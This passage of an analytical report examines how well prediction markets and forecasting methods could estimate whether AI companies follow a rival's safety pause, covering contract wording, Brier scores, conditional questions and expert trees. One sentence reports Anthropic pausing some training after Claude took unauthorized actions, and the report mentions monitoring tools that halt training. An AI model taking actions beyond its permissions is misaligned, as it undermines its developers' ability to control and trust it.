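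If the contract settles Yes, the 10% forecast scores (0.10 − 1)², or 0.81, and the 13% forecast scores about 0.76. If it settles No, they score 0.01 and about 0.017. Given the contract's wording, Yes is much more likely. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster gets a score as bad as 0.81 on one in ten of their 10% forecasts, so this one result can't establish that the traders' judgement was poor.

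### Polymarket's 40% on Anthropic

On October 10, 2026, nine days after OpenAI's second pause ended, Polymarket posted on X that there was a "40% chance Anthropic pauses AI training by end of month". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) said people had considered this scenario fringe only months earlier.

Traders' forecasts of a pause have risen more since June than the percentages alone show, because the forecasts cover periods of very different lengths. On 3 June, Kalshi's traders gave a 10% chance that any of four companies would pause in the next 212 days. Polymarket's traders later gave a 40% chance that one company would pause in the next 21 days. If the risk is spread evenly over each period, the daily chance in the second forecast is nearly fifty times as high. The comparison is rough because the contracts are worded differently,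 but Kalshi's broad terms should have raised its price.

How Polymarket settled the contract is also unclear. Anthropic announced no training pause in October, and the delay reported in Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic delays training of next AI models until January* became public a month after the contract's deadline. No is therefore the more likely outcome, which would give the 40% forecast a score of 0.16. If the rules were loose enough for a Yes, perhaps because some of Anthropic's training environments were still on hold from the summer, the forecast would score 0.36. These scores are so close that neither outcome would be strong evidence about whether 40% was a reasonable estimate. If the contract settled as No, someone who bet on Yes in October because they expected Anthropic to hold back a training run soon would have lost money despite being right about the delay.

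This is also the closest thing to a public forecast of a rival's response. A forecast made after a trigger is already conditional on it. The traders who priced Anthropic's contract on 10 October knew that OpenAI had just stopped and restarted its most advanced training. Their 40% estimate reflected any influence that OpenAI's pause might have had, along with Anthropic's own security problems and other news. Isolating the pause's influence would require at least a price for the same contract from just before the pause became public, and even then other news from the same days could account for the change.

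### Which wordings would have counted OpenAI's August pause?

Several of these questions would have had different answers from one another on the same facts. The table shows how each question's wording, without its deadline, applies to OpenAI's two pauses and Anthropic's delay. The questions in the last two rows come from Manifold.

| What had to happen | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November |
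|---|---|---|---|
| A company pauses a model because it detects dangerous capabilities | Probably yes, for Astra | Unclear; the cause was a network fault | Probably not |
| A company announces a pause of all training runs above some size, for safety | No | Probably yes | Unclear; only pretraining stopped |
| A company pauses training of any model, or other AI research, for safety | Yes | Yes | Probably yes, if a delay is a pause |
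| A very large technology company halts, delays or cuts some AI work, for safety | Yes, if OpenAI is large enough | Yes, if OpenAI is large enough | Yes, if Anthropic is large enough |
| Frontier companies agree not to advance capabilities for at least a month | No | No | No |

OpenAI's August pause doesn't meet the second wording, which includes the word "all", because OpenAI had paused only "parts of its frontier-model development", as Axios put it. Under the first wording, it is doubtful that the RL pause alone would count, since it followed a break-in and not a test result. But OpenAI also held back work on Astra because of what it thought the model might be able to do, which is much closer to detecting a dangerous capability.

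Anthropic's summer pause was just as limited. The company told Axios that it had paused some training environments to gain time to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes, the closed environments in which it runs its models (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). That is a safety reason and would satisfy Kalshi's wording, but the pause fell far short of a halt to all large runs.

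The fourth wording, from Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development*, closely matches what OpenAI did, because it explicitly includes halting the training of specific models and delaying product releases. But it also requires the company to have a market capitalisation above $100 billion or annual revenue above $50 billion. Market capitalisation normally refers to companies whose shares trade publicly, so a private AI developer worth far more than $100 billion might not qualify. Only three people had traded on this question when the price was 25%, so the price is weak evidence.

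The last wording is one item in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, a long list of possible events. The creator's clarification requires an agreement between companies, which excludes Anthropic's six-week delay. The item's title mentions only a capabilities pause "lasting at least a month involving frontier companies", so someone who read only the title might have counted the delay, and would have been forecasting a much more likely event.

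Broadly worded questions can count trivial pauses, and this problem will probably get worse. OpenAI now has monitoring tools that trigger an automatic pause if staff can't resolve an alert within 30 minutes, and Anthropic has built something similar, according to Fortune (2026). If one of these tools stopped a training run for an afternoon, that could count as a pause in training for safety reasons. A 2027 contract with Kalshi's wording might therefore be nearly certain to pay out, and the payout wouldn't show whether a company had given up anything that mattered. Requiring the pause to last at least a week or two would fix most of this.

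### Working out the chance of a second pause

Suppose forecasters answer two questions with the same companies, deadline and definition of a pause. They give a 10% chance that at least one company pauses and a 4% chance that at least two do. Two companies can't pause unless one does, so the chance of a second pause, given a first, is

P(at least two | at least one) = P(at least two) / P(at least one) = 0.04 / 0.10 = 40%

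This calculation is correct but very sensitive to small errors. If the 4% should have been 2%, the answer is 20%, and if it should have been 6%, the answer is 60%. An error of two points is small for these questions, given that Metaculus and Manifold once differed by about seven on identical wording. Kalshi's prices move in one-cent steps, so a price of 4 cents could stand for anything from 3.5% to 4.5%, and a price of 10 cents for 9.5% to 10.5%. Rounding alone could therefore put the answer anywhere between 33% and 47%.

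The joint figure is also the harder of the two to estimate. Suppose there are four companies, each equally likely to pause, and they decide independently. If the chance that at least one pauses is 10%, each company's chance is about 2.6%, and the chance that at least two pause is only 0.4%. The chance of a second pause, given a first, is then about 4%, a tenth of the figure in the example. Choosing between 0.4% and 4% for the joint question therefore means judging how strongly the companies' decisions are correlated, which is what a forecaster wants to find out. People are seldom good at distinguishing probabilities this small, and getting them wrong barely affects the Brier score. If fewer than two companies pause, the two answers score 0.000016 and 0.0016.

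No two published questions form a usable pair. The closest candidate for the joint question is Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023), which was about a commitment to constrain their AI's capabilities before 2026. In mid-2025 its community forecast was 10%, from 58 forecasters, while Metaculus' forecast for a pause by any one of three companies was 2.5%. Dividing the first by the second gives 400%, which is impossible for a probability. By late 2025, the forecasts had fallen to 0.5% and 0.1%, a ratio of 500%. These forecasts are consistent, but dividing them is meaningless because the first event isn't a special case of the second: three companies can sign a statement without any of them stopping a training run.

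A similar mismatch appears on Manifold. In early 2025, traders gave a 16% chance that OpenAI would voluntarily pause "capabilities R&D" before 2027, and a 4% chance that OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would announce before 2026 that it was pausing all large training runs. The first question covered fewer companies, but it allowed an extra year and probably a less drastic kind of pause.

Even a well-matched pair of questions would give a slightly different forecast from the one a company is likely to need. In the example, 40% is the chance that some second company pauses before the deadline. If there are three equally likely rivals and no more than one of them follows, the chance for any particular rival is about 13%. The second pause might also come ten months after the first, too late to count as a follow-on pause within 60 days. The ratio, like any conditional forecast, also doesn't show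 whether the first pause influenced the second or both had a common cause.

### The missing question

No question on any of the four sites appears to have been explicitly conditional on a named company's pause, such as "If OpenAI pauses a training run, will Google pause one within 60 days?" The closest is a Manifold question about whether the AI safety community will achieve a significant global slowdown by the end of 2027, which requires any two of three conditions to be met. One condition is that at least three of the top five labs publicly commit to significant voluntary slowdowns and carry them out, regardless of which lab goes first or whether the others are responding to it. The other two conditions concern governments.

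In early 2025, traders on Manifold also gave a 63% chance that OpenAI would announce by 2027 that it was cooperating with Google, DeepMind, Anthropic or Meta to reduce racing. They gave a 5% chance that an international pause on large training runs would be in effect on 1 January 2028. Neither forecast is an estimate of how likely a particular company would be to pause if a rival did.

A forecasting site could easily collect some of the missing forecasts by opening a question about each rival on the day a company announces a pause. The trigger has already happened by then, so nobody has to annul the question. A site could have done this on 18 August, and could still do it for Anthropic's delay, since the 60-day window runs to 29 January. The forecasts would come too late to help Anthropic decide whether to delay, but they would build a scored record for the next company considering a delay.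 A company that wants an estimate before it commits needs forecasters to answer a conditional question, and Metaculus has a paired format for this.

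## Conditional pairs on Metaculus and the accuracy of conditional questions

A conditional pair on Metaculus links two yes-or-no questions, a parent question about whether the trigger will happen and a child question about the event that may depend on it. Forecasters give the child question two probabilities. The "if yes" forecast assumes that the parent resolves Yes, and the "if no" forecast assumes that it resolves No. Once the parent resolves, Metaculus scores only the forecast for the branch that happened and annuls the other.

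Metaculus (2023) introduced conditional pairs with an example about search engines. The parent question was whether Microsoft's Bing would reach 5% of the search market by March 2024, and the child question was whether the market value of Alphabet, Google's owner, would fall below $1 trillion. The community forecast for the child was 56% if Bing reached 5% and 44% if it didn't. If Bing fell short and Alphabet still dropped below $1 trillion, the 44% forecast would get a Brier score of (0.44 − 1)², or about 0.31. The 56% forecast would not be scored, even though it was closer to the outcome, because it applied only if Bing reached 5%.

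### A pair for an OpenAI pause

A pause is harder to fit into this format. The window for a follow-on pause opens with the trigger, but the child question also needs an answer if there is no trigger, and then there is no date to count from. The simplest solution is to name a substitute date in advance. Here is a complete pair, with OpenAI as the first company and Google as the rival:

- Parent: Will OpenAI begin and announce a qualifying pause between 1 January and 30 June 2027?
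- Child: Will Google begin a qualifying pause within 60 days after the start date?
- Start date: the day OpenAI announces its first qualifying pause. If it announces none by 30 June, the start date is 1 April 2027, the middle of the period.
- Qualifying pause: the company stops or postpones a pretraining or RL run for one of its most capable models for at least 14 days, and gives safety or security as a reason. The run must have been under way or scheduled. Delays caused only by faulty hardware or a shortage of computing power don't count.
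- Evidence: a dated statement by the company, or a report by an outside evaluator with access to its training. If neither has appeared by 31 October 2027, the question resolves No.

Anthropic's November delay would meet this definition, and OpenAI's two-week RL pause in the summer of 2026 would just meet it. OpenAI's September pause would not, because it lasted 11 days. The evidence rule could also make the child question wrongly resolve No. The latest possible window closes on 29 August, so this would happen if Google paused that month and took four months to disclose it, as Anthropic did with its April freeze.

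Suppose a forecaster gives the parent a 30% chance and the child 20% if yes and 8% if no. The overall chance of a pause by Google in the window is then

P(F) = P(T) × P(F|T) + P(not T) × P(F|not T) = 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.08 = 11.6%

This weighted average is called the law of total probability, and it can be used to check forecasts before anything has happened. If the same forecaster said 25% when asked about Google alone, at least one of the answers must be wrong, because no weighted average of 20% and 8% can exceed 20%. Forecasters also give the 20% directly in a conditional pair, so they don't have to calculate it by dividing one small probability by another.

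If OpenAI pauses and Google doesn't, the 20% forecast scores 0.04 and the 8% forecast is never tested. The 12-point gap reflects how closely the forecaster thinks the two companies' pauses are linked, but a common cause could explain the whole gap.

Metaculus later extended the format so that the child question can have a number or a date as its answer. Forecasters could then estimate how many days of delay Google would accept in each branch, which would capture partial slowdowns that a yes-or-no question misses.

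### The Conditional Cup

Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* (2023), a tournament made up entirely of conditional pairs, is the obvious place to check how accurate such forecasts are. Entrants forecast both branches of each pair. The tournament opened on 18 October 2023 with two pairs and was due to add one a week until the end of 2024, for about 60 in all. The questions had resolved by 8 January 2025, and Metaculus announced the winners on 25 February.

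Metaculus doesn't appear to have published an accuracy figure for the Cup, or even the number of "if yes" forecasts it scored. The list of winners shows only who forecast better than the other entrants, and even the winners could have been badly calibrated.

The tournament's size would have limited even a full analysis. Only one branch of each pair can be scored, so 60 pairs give each entrant at most 60 scored forecasts. If a third of the parents came true, only 20 of those would be "if yes" forecasts.

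The six examples in Metaculus' launch posts suggest that a third may be optimistic. Three of the parents were dramatic events with deadlines in or before 2024: Ukraine cutting Russia's land bridge to Crimea, a bilateral ceasefire in Ukraine, and a US debt default. None of them happened, so a site could have scored only the "if no" forecasts. A fourth parent, that the US would *not* ban TikTok before 2024, did come true, but it only required things to stay as they were. The six examples were chosen to explain the format and are not a representative sample, but people do tend to write conditional questions about events that would change a great deal, and most such events don't happen by the deadline.

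### Intelligence tournaments and election markets

IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, funded much larger experiments in the 2010s through its Aggregative Contingent Estimation programme (ACE), a four-year forecasting competition on world events. *Confidence Calibration in a Multi-Year Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, by Moore, Swift and colleagues, lists questions from 2011 to 2014. They include at least one explicit conditional, on whether the International Monetary Fund would announce sanctions on Argentina before February 2013 if it had announced by 19 December 2012 that Argentina's growth and inflation data were inadequate.

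There doesn't seem to be a published accuracy figure for ACE's conditional questions alone. Someone could probably calculate one, because IARPA (2017) released millions of forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, one of the competing teams.

IARPA also funded two combinatorial prediction markets, DAGGRE and SciCast, run by researchers at George Mason University. A combinatorial market lets people bet on one event given another as easily as on a single event. DAGGRE covered foreign affairs from September 2011 to May 2013, with about 100 questions open at a time and about 300 users a month, according to *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2016). SciCast covered science and technology and grew to more than 10,000 users and about 800 questions, according to the paper *SciCast* (Laskey, Hanson and colleagues, 2015).

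On SciCast, a trader could change a conditional probability directly. Suppose the market put the probability that Google would pause if OpenAI paused first at 10%, and a trader raised it to 30%. With SciCast's scoring formula set to a scale of 100 points, the trader would gain about 110 points if both companies paused and lose about 25 if only OpenAI did. If OpenAI didn't pause, SciCast would cancel the trade.

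DAGGRE's software kept all its probabilities consistent with one another, so traders could not produce a conditional probability above 100%. But consistent forecasts can still be wrong, and neither project appears to have published separate accuracy figures for its conditional trades.

The closest thing to a scored record comes from WiseQ, a play-money market on the 2012 US elections. *A Combinatorial Prediction Market for the U.S. Elections*, by Dudík, Lahaie and colleagues, reports that 437 people made 3,137 trades on it, and that more than a third of them bet on combinations, such as one party winning both Ohio and Virginia. The researchers scored WiseQ's probabilities for the four possible outcomes of every pair of the 51 presidential contests (the states plus Washington, DC), or 5,100 outcomes in all.

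They compared these with forecasts from PredictWise, which combined polls, betting markets and a statistical model. PredictWise forecast only single contests, so the researchers had to combine its figures using two rules of thumb. One treated the states as independent. The other assumed that a candidate who won a state would also win every state where PredictWise had given them a better chance. WiseQ beat both, and by more than it beat PredictWise on single contests.

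That is encouraging for conditional forecasts, which depend on joint probabilities like these. But all 5,100 outcomes come from just 51 results on one night, and a national swing affects many states at once. Some of the accuracy may also belong to the designers, who had to choose opening prices for the pairs. If a and b are the chances that the Republican wins each of two states, they set the chance of winning both at

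(1 − ρ)ab + ρ × min(a, b)

where ρ runs from 0, for independent results, to 1, for the strongest possible link.

By the same formula, if two AI companies each have a 10% chance of pausing, the chance that the second pauses given that the first does is 10% when ρ is 0, 37% when ρ is 0.3, and 100% when ρ is 1. Forecasters can estimate ρ for American states from many past elections, but they have hardly any past pauses by AI companies to work from.

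WiseQ's conditional forecasts also illustrate how the more surprising branch tends to go untested. On 4 October 2012, the morning after the first presidential debate, the market put Barack Obama's chance of winning the presidency at more than 90% if he won Ohio, and Mitt Romney's at only 41% if Romney won Ohio. Obama won both the state and the election, so his forecast had an excellent Brier score of less than 0.01. The Romney forecast, the more surprising of the two, can't be scored because he lost Ohio.

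On Manifold, annulled conditional markets normally resolve "N/A". *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, a calibration study of the site, leaves them out. Nobody appears to have published a separate analysis of the conditional markets whose conditions were met.

### Accuracy on ordinary questions

Ordinary questions have a larger track record than conditional ones. *The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026), a study of Polymarket, covers 188,509 resolved markets, about 3,000 times the number of pairs in the Conditional Cup.

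Accuracy varies widely between kinds of question. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) compares prediction markets about whether people would achieve their own goals with markets about outside events. The final prices had an average Brier score of 0.105 for personal goals and 0.049 for markets that other users created about outside events, where a lower score is better. Traders were also slightly too optimistic about the goals, giving them an average chance of 49.4% when people achieved 45.0% of them. A rival's pause also depends on people's decisions, so the score for personal goals may be the better guide, although a rival may not want to pause in the way that people want to achieve their own goals.

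AI questions have also been hard to forecast. In March 2023, Metaculus' track record page showed an average Brier score of 0.126 for community forecasts across all subjects and 0.237 for those on AI, barely better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Only a few dozen AI questions had resolved by then. A separate analysis by Metaculus found that its AI forecasts clearly beat naive baselines, so the 0.237 may understate their accuracy.

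There is no published figure for conditional questions to compare with these. If one appears, the fair comparison would be with ordinary forecasts made equally early, because forecasters have to make an "if yes" forecast before the parent resolves, which may be months before the child does. Final market prices would be an unfair comparison because they are set when the answer is often nearly known.

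### Do language models give consistent conditional forecasts?

Language models can answer thousands of related questions, so researchers can check the answers against one another without waiting for outcomes. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues did this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) with models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One of their ten checks was whether the chance of P, multiplied by the chance of Q given P, equalled the model's forecast that both would happen. Another was whether the weighted average of the "if yes" and "if no" forecasts equalled the unconditional forecast. They measured each inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts.

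Forecasters with more consistent conditional probabilities also had better Brier scores, with a correlation above 0.9. Those scores were for ordinary questions, so the result shows that consistency is a sign of a good forecaster in general, but not that the conditional forecasts were accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the model did better on the checks they had adjusted for, but did not improve on other checks or in accuracy.

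Newer models often give more consistent probability estimates than one might expect. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) gave seven of them short sets of records, such as a news source's past reports, and asked about a claim the source had made. In separate conversations, each model estimated the chance that the claim was true, the chance that the source was careful, and the chance that the claim was true if the source was careful and if it was careless. The model's direct estimate that the claim was true differed from the one implied by its other answers by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5.

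Three other models (Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro) had larger inconsistencies, equivalent to roughly 7 to 9 percentage points for a probability near 50%, and these persisted when Potash reworded the questions. Models that reasoned longer were no more consistent. Within every model, larger inconsistencies went with larger errors, so an inconsistency is a useful warning that an answer may be unreliable.

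Potash's questions had known correct answers and included the evidence needed to reach them. Forecasts of real events involve more guesswork. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) gives examples from Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, set to reason only briefly. In one, the model gave a 3% chance of at least 1,000 deaths from direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027, but 10% when the question asked whether the death toll would "reach four figures". If a trigger's probability rose from 3% to 10% in the same way while the joint probability stayed at 2%, the implied conditional forecast would fall from 67% to 20%.

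Consistency checks are also weakest when the trigger is unlikely. Potash left out questions with probabilities below 10% or above 90%, because near 0 or 1 the answers would agree almost automatically. With a 3% trigger, raising the "if yes" forecast from 10% to 70% raises the child's overall probability by only 1.8 points. That is about the average inconsistency of the two best models, so a model could give almost any "if yes" forecast for a rare trigger without the check catching it.

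### How unlikely triggers shrink the record

Suppose a forecasting site runs 1,000 conditional pairs and each parent has a 3% chance. About 30 parents will resolve Yes, so the site will be able to score about 30 "if yes" forecasts. If all 30 were forecasts of 50%, and the cases were independent, the standard error of the observed frequency would be

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) ≈ 0.09

or about 9 percentage points. Even if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated, the observed frequency could easily be anywhere from 32% to 68%. At the Conditional Cup's rate of one pair a week, collecting those 30 results would take 19 years.

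The table shows how quickly the evidence shrinks as triggers become less likely.

| Chance of each trigger | "If yes" forecasts scored from 1,000 pairs | Standard error for a frequency near 50% | Pairs needed for a standard error of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 2.2 points | 200 |
| 20% | 200 | 3.5 points | 500 |
| 10% | 100 | 5.0 points | 1,000 |
| 3% | 30 | 9.1 points | about 3,300 |
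| 1% | 10 | 15.8 points | 10,000 |

These figures are optimistic for forecasts about pauses. Real forecasts would range from 0% to 100%, with only a handful at each level. The cases wouldn't be independent either. If the 30 forecasts came from six pauses with five rivals each, and responses to the same pause had a correlation of 0.5, they would be equivalent to only about 10 independent cases, and the standard error would rise to 16 points.

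Adding forecasters doesn't solve the problem. In early 2026, 173 AI bots forecast in a Metaculus contest with 297 scored questions. Bots like these could easily forecast any number of conditional pairs, but each pair would still have only one outcome, no matter how many bots forecast it.

An average score for all conditional forecasts would also hide the problem. In the example with 1,000 pairs, about 970 of the scored forecasts are "if no" forecasts, which are mostly forecasts of what will happen if things go on as expected. If a forecaster's "if yes" forecasts were terrible, each scoring 0.25 worse than it should, the overall average would worsen by only 0.0075. If Metaculus publishes results for the Cup, it should therefore report the two branches separately.

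### Does calibration carry over to rare triggers?

One could try to work around the shortage by assuming that forecasters who are well calibrated on likely triggers will also be well calibrated on rare ones. This assumption is partly reasonable, because good forecasters tend to have habits that help with any question, such as checking how often similar events have happened. Once the trigger occurs, the child also becomes an ordinary question of the kind they are used to.

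But calibration doesn't carry over reliably even between ordinary questions. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds that calibration on Kalshi and Polymarket varies with the subject, the time left before the question resolves and trade size. Prices on political questions, for example, are often too close to 50%.

Evidence from sports betting is more relevant to conditional forecasts. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) examines contracts on American basketball, baseball and ice hockey games. It finds that in the middle of a contract's life, prices were well calibrated for single games but not for parlays, bets that pay out only if several results all happen. "OpenAI pauses and Google follows" has the same structure as a parlay. Sports traders also have many games a week to learn from, so people forecasting AI pauses would probably do no better.

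When a trigger is rare, forecasters also have to guess why it would happen. A likely trigger usually has a cause that people can already see coming, but a 3% trigger often happens because of something hardly anyone had considered. Suppose a pause at OpenAI could come either from a fault in its own systems or from an incident that alarms the whole industry, and that a rival has a 10% chance of following in the first case and a 60% chance in the second. If a forecaster thinks 80% of possible pauses would be of the first kind, the right "if yes" forecast is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60%, or 20%. If 80% would be of the second kind, it is 50%.

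To forecast in June 2026 whether Anthropic would pause if OpenAI did, a forecaster would have had to imagine a reason for OpenAI to pause. Few people would have predicted the Hugging Face incident, or that it would prompt Anthropic to check its own tests, so even someone who understood Anthropic very well could have given a poor conditional forecast.

A site can partly test conditional forecasts without waiting for the child question to resolve, by comparing the "if yes" forecast from just before a trigger with the ordinary forecast for the child just after it. Any single trigger may bring surprising news, but over many triggers the changes should average out to about zero. If forecasts kept jumping from around 20% to around 45%, forecasters would clearly be misjudging the circumstances in which triggers happen. This test would need fewer triggers than ordinary scoring because probabilities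 usually vary less than yes-or-no outcomes. However, it compares forecasters only with their own later opinions, which could also be wrong.

Some triggers are no longer rare. OpenAI paused twice for repairs in 2026, so a forecast above 50% might be reasonable for a parent question about another such pause in the next six months. Forecasters could build a modest record on such pauses within a few years, but not on delays that no incident prompted, like Anthropic's in November.

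## Expert interviews and conditional trees

The "if yes" forecast in a conditional pair averages over all the circumstances in which the first company might pause. A conditional tree separates those circumstances by starting from one final question, branching on events that would change the answer, and giving each branch a probability.

In *Conditional Trees*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way of building such trees from interviews with experts. Their final question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and none of their questions was about how rivals would respond to a pause. But the method suits any subject, including pauses, on which informed people disagree about which events matter.

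### From interviews to questions

The project ran from May 2022 to October 2023. The researchers interviewed 24 people individually for about an hour each. Twenty-one were specialists in AI or existential risk, and three were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events.

Each interviewee first gave a probability of extinction. They then suggested events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by about 2030 and would make extinction much more likely. They chose the best one, described it in more detail and gave their probability of extinction if it happened. Then they did the same for two later dates, such as 2050 and 2070, along a single path of growing danger. Anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions would win $1,000.

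Interviewees tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events, and the researchers suspected that their own technique encouraged this. Interviews about pauses would probably have the same problem. "China agrees to stop" comes to mind more easily than "the rival's security team finds the same fault", but the second may well be the more useful branch.

A separate team turned the suggestions into 75 forecasting questions. One expert had imagined AI locking large numbers of people out of some important part of life, followed by an inadequate response. The finished question lists five ways this lockout could happen by 2030, such as AI systems preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a democracy from taking part in a national election, but it omits the inadequate response. Similarly, a question about whether a rival sincerely follows with its own pause could omit the sincerity if it were rewritten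 as "stops a training run for 14 days".

Eight forecasters, seven of them official superforecasters and the eighth with a comparable record, then rated the questions. They spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions and later about 20 minutes on each of 13 of them, estimating the chance of the event and the chance of extinction if it happened. At first they often gave impossible answers, in which the event and extinction together were more likely than extinction overall, and the researchers asked them to revise. Finally, the forecasters made forecasts for all 16 combinations of yes and no answers to four of the highest-rated questions, as a full tree requires.

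### Value of information

The researchers ranked questions by their value of information (VOI), the amount by which a forecaster expects the answer to change their forecast of the final question. If c is the event and U is the final outcome, then

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U))

where D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when the forecast doesn't change, and it grows as the new forecast p moves away from the old one, q.

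A forecaster who is already nearly certain about U can't learn much more about it from any question, so McCaslin and colleagues also divided each VOI by its maximum for that forecaster, the value of learning U itself. The result is the percentage of the forecaster's uncertainty that the question would remove on average.

Suppose a forecaster gives a rival a 20% chance of pausing. Another event has a 50% chance of happening, and would raise the forecast to 30% if it happened and lower it to 10% if it didn't. Learning whether it happened would remove 6.5% of the uncertainty on average. For an event with a 1% chance of happening that would raise the forecast to 90%, the figure is only 2.3%. The value of information (VOI) therefore tends to be higher for questions that have a reasonable chance of changing the forecast.

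VOI's main limitation is that it measures how far an answer would move someone's opinion, not whether the opinion was right before or after. A forecaster who wrongly believed that every company copies the market leader would give a very high VOI to the question of whether the leader will pause. The calculation doesn't include calibration or Brier scores, and McCaslin and colleagues write that they don't know whether people are accurate when they make conditional forecasts.

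### How much the nine-fold result shows

The researchers compared their 13 best-studied questions with ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 had a higher average VOI, as a percentage of the maximum, than any of the ten. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative. If there were no difference between the two sets, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 2.5% of the time (p = .025). Among questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, those from the interviews were on average eleven times as informative, but the researchers did not count this difference as statistically significant (p = .10).

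The nine-fold figure depends heavily on one forecaster. The top question for 2030, about AI locking people out of parts of life, would remove 3.55% of the forecasters' uncertainty on average. One of the eight estimated 25%, which accounts for nearly all of that average. Two months earlier, in the one-minute round, the same person had estimated 1.8%. Judging from the published averages, the interview questions would still have been about six or seven times as informative as the popular ones if that forecaster had agreed with the others.

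The ratings were also unstable in general. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between each forecaster's one-minute and 20-minute ratings was 0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Forecasters may have thought harder the second time, and the wording of a few questions had changed. But two months is a short time for people's views about which events matter to change so much.

The comparison was also somewhat lopsided. Most of the 13 questions were chosen partly for their high ratings in the first round, while the popular questions were never meant to predict extinction. One popular question asked whether a language model would beat a top chess player. The study is therefore decent evidence that interviews can produce questions that a small group of forecasters finds more informative than popular ones, but the ratio would probably be quite different with another eight people.

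These eight were also unusually alike. They gave extinction an average probability of 0.25%, compared with 16.8% for a group of worried experts who rated some of the same questions. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters underestimated the past 18 months of AI progress more than AI experts did. A panel on pauses should therefore include people who know how the companies work, even if they are less practised at giving probabilities.

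### Panels on slowdowns

A later panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting group, came closer to the subject of pauses. Oscar summarises it in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*. TED-AI means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The panel gave a 19% chance that deliberate slowing, whether voluntary or required by government, would delay TED-AI by a year or more. Some members thought existing voluntary measures might already have delayed it by a month.

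The panel forecast total delay, not how any particular rival would respond, but some of its reasoning applies to both. Members expected a voluntary slowdown to be much harder to achieve across a broad group of companies than at one or two. They thought a broad slowdown might require government action, which an AI-caused catastrophe would make more likely. They disagreed widely about China, which partly explains why their estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would stretch to two ranged from 17% to 80%. Pooling such estimates into a single number hides the disagreement, but a conditional tree would show which branch it came from.

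In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. Some of those who expected a later date argued that voluntary restraint by companies takes the place of government action. If so, companies that pause may be making regulation less likely, which would weaken one reason for their rivals to pause too.

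*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) considers, among other claims, whether a developer would take an AI system offline within a day of learning that the system's main safety claim was false. To judge this, assessors must estimate whether executives would accept the consequences. The paper uses a variation of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise. The same procedure would work for forecasting whether a rival would pause, since that also depends on what executives will give up.

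Panels like these are expensive. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) worried about the shortage of people who understand both AI development and the relevant risks, and wanted to test language models as substitutes. Models may be quite good at suggesting branches. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes a small 2023 contest in which people judged questions from a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to be more informative, on average, than those from human participants.

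Assigning probabilities to the branches is harder. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but did significantly worse on conditional ones when FRI tested them about a year earlier. The specialists Alexander consulted thought the models had improved since then but were still behind top superforecasters. For now, it seems sensible to let models propose branches and have people check the probabilities.

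### Four branches for a rival's response

This tree's final question is whether a particular American rival will begin a follow-on pause within 60 days of the trigger. A forecaster could know, or at least estimate, each of the four branches soon after the first company's announcement.

#### The reason for the pause

A pause is more persuasive when its cause could also exist at the rival. If the first company has found that a common training method teaches models to hide their mistakes, the evidence is relevant to the rival's models too. Staff at the rival will read the same report and ask what their own company is doing. Many will probably be sympathetic to a pause. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) covers a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Business customers may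 also ask what the rival is doing, particularly those who would be liable if its model harmed someone. If the rival expects regulators to require a fix eventually, it loses less by stopping now.

If a company pauses because its network was badly configured, the rival has an easy answer to all of these people. It can also use the announcement to win customers by pointing out that its own systems don't have the fault.

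#### Length and verifiability

A short pause with an end date is easier for rivals to match and to explain to investors than one that might last a year. But it can be too short for rivals to respond to, as OpenAI's September pause probably was.

Verification matters because a rival that also pauses when the first pause isn't real falls behind for no benefit. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes Anthropic's view that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". An outside evaluator's report that the training run has stopped would partly address the need for verification. Without one, the rival's board may suspect that the first company is presenting a hardware problem as a safety decision.

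A developer could lose staff whether or not it pauses. Some researchers want to work on the largest models and may join a competitor if their employer pauses for months, while others may resign if it doesn't pause. A short pause limits how many leave for a competitor.

#### The first company's lead

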